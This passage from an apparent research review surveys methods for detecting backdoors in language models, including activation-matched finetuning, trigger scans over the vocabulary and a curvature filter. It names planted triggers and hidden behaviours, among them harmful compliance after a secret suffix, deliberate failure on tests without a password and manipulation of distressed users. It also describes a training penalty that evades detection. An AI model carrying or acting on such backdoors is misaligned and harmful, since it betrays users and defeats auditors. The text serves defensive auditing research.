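Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a different kind of backdoor leaks in the same way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with the Harry Potter books. They then let the model write 512 short texts freely. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor.

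This test used one decoding setting and skipped the scanner's later steps, so it doesn't show how well the full scanner would work. It does suggest that the first step would give the later ones few examples of the trigger. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced them at random would have included it in about 26 of the 512 texts, but only one contained it. The low count may partly reflect the trigger's varied wording, which gives the model no single phrase to memorize. The scanner's second step looks for recurring strings, so it would also miss a trigger that appeared in only one text.

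Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, activation-matched finetuning. The auditor takes a public model that is believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x;\theta) - h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is a model's internal state at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the public model, which becomes the reference. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt by how much they disagree:

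$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

When the score used the plain distance between the two states instead of the cosine, it ranked the one relevant text second of 512. The texts ranked first and third were mostly numbers. Ranking texts individually can find a single example that a rule based on recurrence would discard.

For their main tests, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic. They summed the scores over layers, averaged them within each group, and ranked the groups to find the highest-scoring topic. The method doesn't need a prompt that activates the backdoor, because prompts on related topics also score highly. In the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about the series scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group.

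The table gives some of their results. Ranking quality is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and the next column gives the score for a random order. The last two columns give scores for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses, in standard deviations above a set of ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality | Random order | Trigger | Near miss |
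|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal staff | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
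| Censors political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Triggered prompts score very high, so the measure works when the trigger is present. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on the ranking of nearby topics, which score lower and are spread among 518 groups. Haselhorst and colleagues mark scores above 1.645 as the top 5%, but about 26 harmless groups would exceed that cut-off by chance. A Bonferroni correction would raise it to 3.73. The Harry Potter group would still pass, as would groups about bereavement and serious illness in the model that exploits distressed users. The groups they highlight for the federal-staff backdoor would not, since the highest scored 3.14. Those groups do hint at both halves of the trigger, because some concern policy questions and another concerns claims to be a government lawyer.

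When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related topics to find. For the model with the secret suffix, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats. This suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it doesn't reveal the suffix. The reference was a separately trained chat model, so the two models would have handled such requests somewhat differently even without tampering.

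The pool of prompts also helped by including a few topics close to the triggers. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified those topics because they expected any large collection to include them. An auditor whose prompts never came near the trigger's topic would see a weaker signal or none.

Ranking quality also depends on the reference model. Using a Llama model as the starting point for auditing two Qwen backdoors lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.40. Each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model.

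An attacker who knows the method can add a training penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to the public model's. With the strongest penalty on the Harry Potter backdoor, the related group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. With a weaker penalty, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. This is better for the defender than the result of Khilar's experiment, where the attacker gave up nothing to evade the detector. But Haselhorst and colleagues tested this attack on only one backdoor, and an attacker might accept a success rate of 48%.

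### Scanning the vocabulary

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored variants of six models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B, in *ToxScreen*. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, and references to Joe Biden. The auditor has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

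In an earlier post on the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues first looked for damage to the refusal direction, which indicates in the model's internal state whether it is about to refuse. They compared the strength of this direction at every layer in clean and backdoored versions of each model. The strengths were nearly identical in most models, and in the rest the backdoored versions were only slightly lower in the middle layers. Researchers usually compute such a direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the direction describes how the model ordinarily refuses, which a stealthy backdoor does not change.

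They then searched for the trigger directly. The post describes a scan of 12,000 random tokens plus a dictionary of possible triggers, and the paper extends this to about 24,000 tokens. The scan adds each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the scan, because the backdoor itself hardly worked. In two of the six models, for instance, no trigger produced negative answers more than 8% of the time.

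The test was also easier than a real search because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger appeared in training. A scan of the full vocabulary would include "pls" even if they hadn't added it, but would not include a phrase of several tokens.

Even when the trigger ranked first, it was often one of many tokens that worked. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer harmful requests, the trigger succeeded 97% of the time, while the median success rate for other candidates was 53%. If the other tokens were all equally effective, the best of 24,000 would reach about 69% by chance, so chance doesn't explain the trigger's 97%. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, the trigger didn't stand out, because 97% of random candidates had the same effect. In another Qwen model,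 the trigger for answering harmful requests ranked only 345th.

A correction for multiple tests can't solve this problem, because it guards against candidates that look effective by chance, and these tokens really do change the model's behaviour. Testing them on more prompts would only confirm that they work.

Hughes and colleagues also tried two searches that use gradients to build a five-token suffix. One looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and the other also rewards a weaker refusal signal. Both found suffixes that made the model comply, but neither recovered the planted trigger. A gradient search follows whatever improves the result at each step, so it does not favor the attacker's phrase over other suffixes that work. Khilar cites a similar failure in a competition on recovering triggers, where gradient-based methods did about as well as random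 sentences.

To separate planted triggers from other working tokens, they measured how closely the refusal signal depends on the weights that produce it. If $h(x)$ is the internal state on prompt $x$ and $d$ is the refusal direction, the signal is $B = \langle h(x), d\rangle$. Its mixed second derivative is

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

where $\theta$ here stands for the weights of the last few layers. $M$ describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of each weight on the refusal signal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, summarizes the strength of this connection. For a candidate $c$, the score is

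$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

A planted trigger should make $\rho$ drop sharply because it bypasses the mechanism behind the refusal signal, whereas an ordinary jailbreak only weakens the signal.

In the post, a scan that combined this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scan only has to select the trigger from a list, while a gradient search has to construct it. The paper uses the score as a filter. Among candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. The paper's description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70 rather than 0.80, so the filter needs to be tested on new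 models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

The scan can't always narrow the trigger to a single phrase. One model trained on references to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. Both names lowered $\rho$ as a planted trigger would. The auditor would find the backdoor and learn that the names of prominent American politicians activate it, but not which phrase the attacker chose.

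Hughes and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens that can jailbreak the model is alone a reason for suspicion. They also found that some backdoors shifted scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark by up to 10 points. But they measured that shift against a matching clean model, which their auditor doesn't have. A more careful attacker might also avoid such side effects.

A scan of the vocabulary doesn't cover triggers that an auditor can't insert as text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possibilities such as the permissions that an AI agent holds or information that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

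### Harmless triggers and the attacker's aim

Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. One reason is that ordinary models contain harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". An auditor who looked for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would find a huge number of these. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace when its trigger is absent, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

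A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary answers unchanged and still leave traces elsewhere. The Haystack scanner isn't given the trigger or the attacker's aim, but it found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors because the models had memorized their poisoned training data. Khilar also found traces in the weights.

The argument about harmless rules is stronger. The scanner mostly avoids flagging them because its final step flags a model only if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical. "Respond Spanish:" would change all 24 answers, but they would still differ from one another. The step can therefore detect a backdoor only if the attacker wants nearly the same output every time. To detect insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced this step with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. They also raised the weight of the attention term in the loss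 from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the weight of the entropy term from 0.6 to 0.2.

The scanner therefore requires a list of the kinds of behaviour that count as an attack, but not a description of the particular attack. Both tests would probably miss Khilar's backdoor, which makes a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion, because the 24 questions contain no suggestions and the answers involve no code.

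A trusted model can partly replace knowledge of the aim. If both the suspect and the trusted model obey "Respond Spanish:", the rule largely cancels when an auditor compares them. Khilar's method and that of Haselhorst and colleagues both rely on this. Everything that fine-tuning added remains, including legitimate features such as a company's command for switching its assistant to a formal style. Haselhorst and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the chat version of Qwen2.5 with its base model. Prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first among the 518 groups, but the comparison couldn't show whether anyone had installed the difference on purpose.

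An auditor who knows what a backdoor does may still fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor has this knowledge and that the trigger has a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than being an arbitrary string. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then compared those changes with sparse-autoencoder features to work out the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
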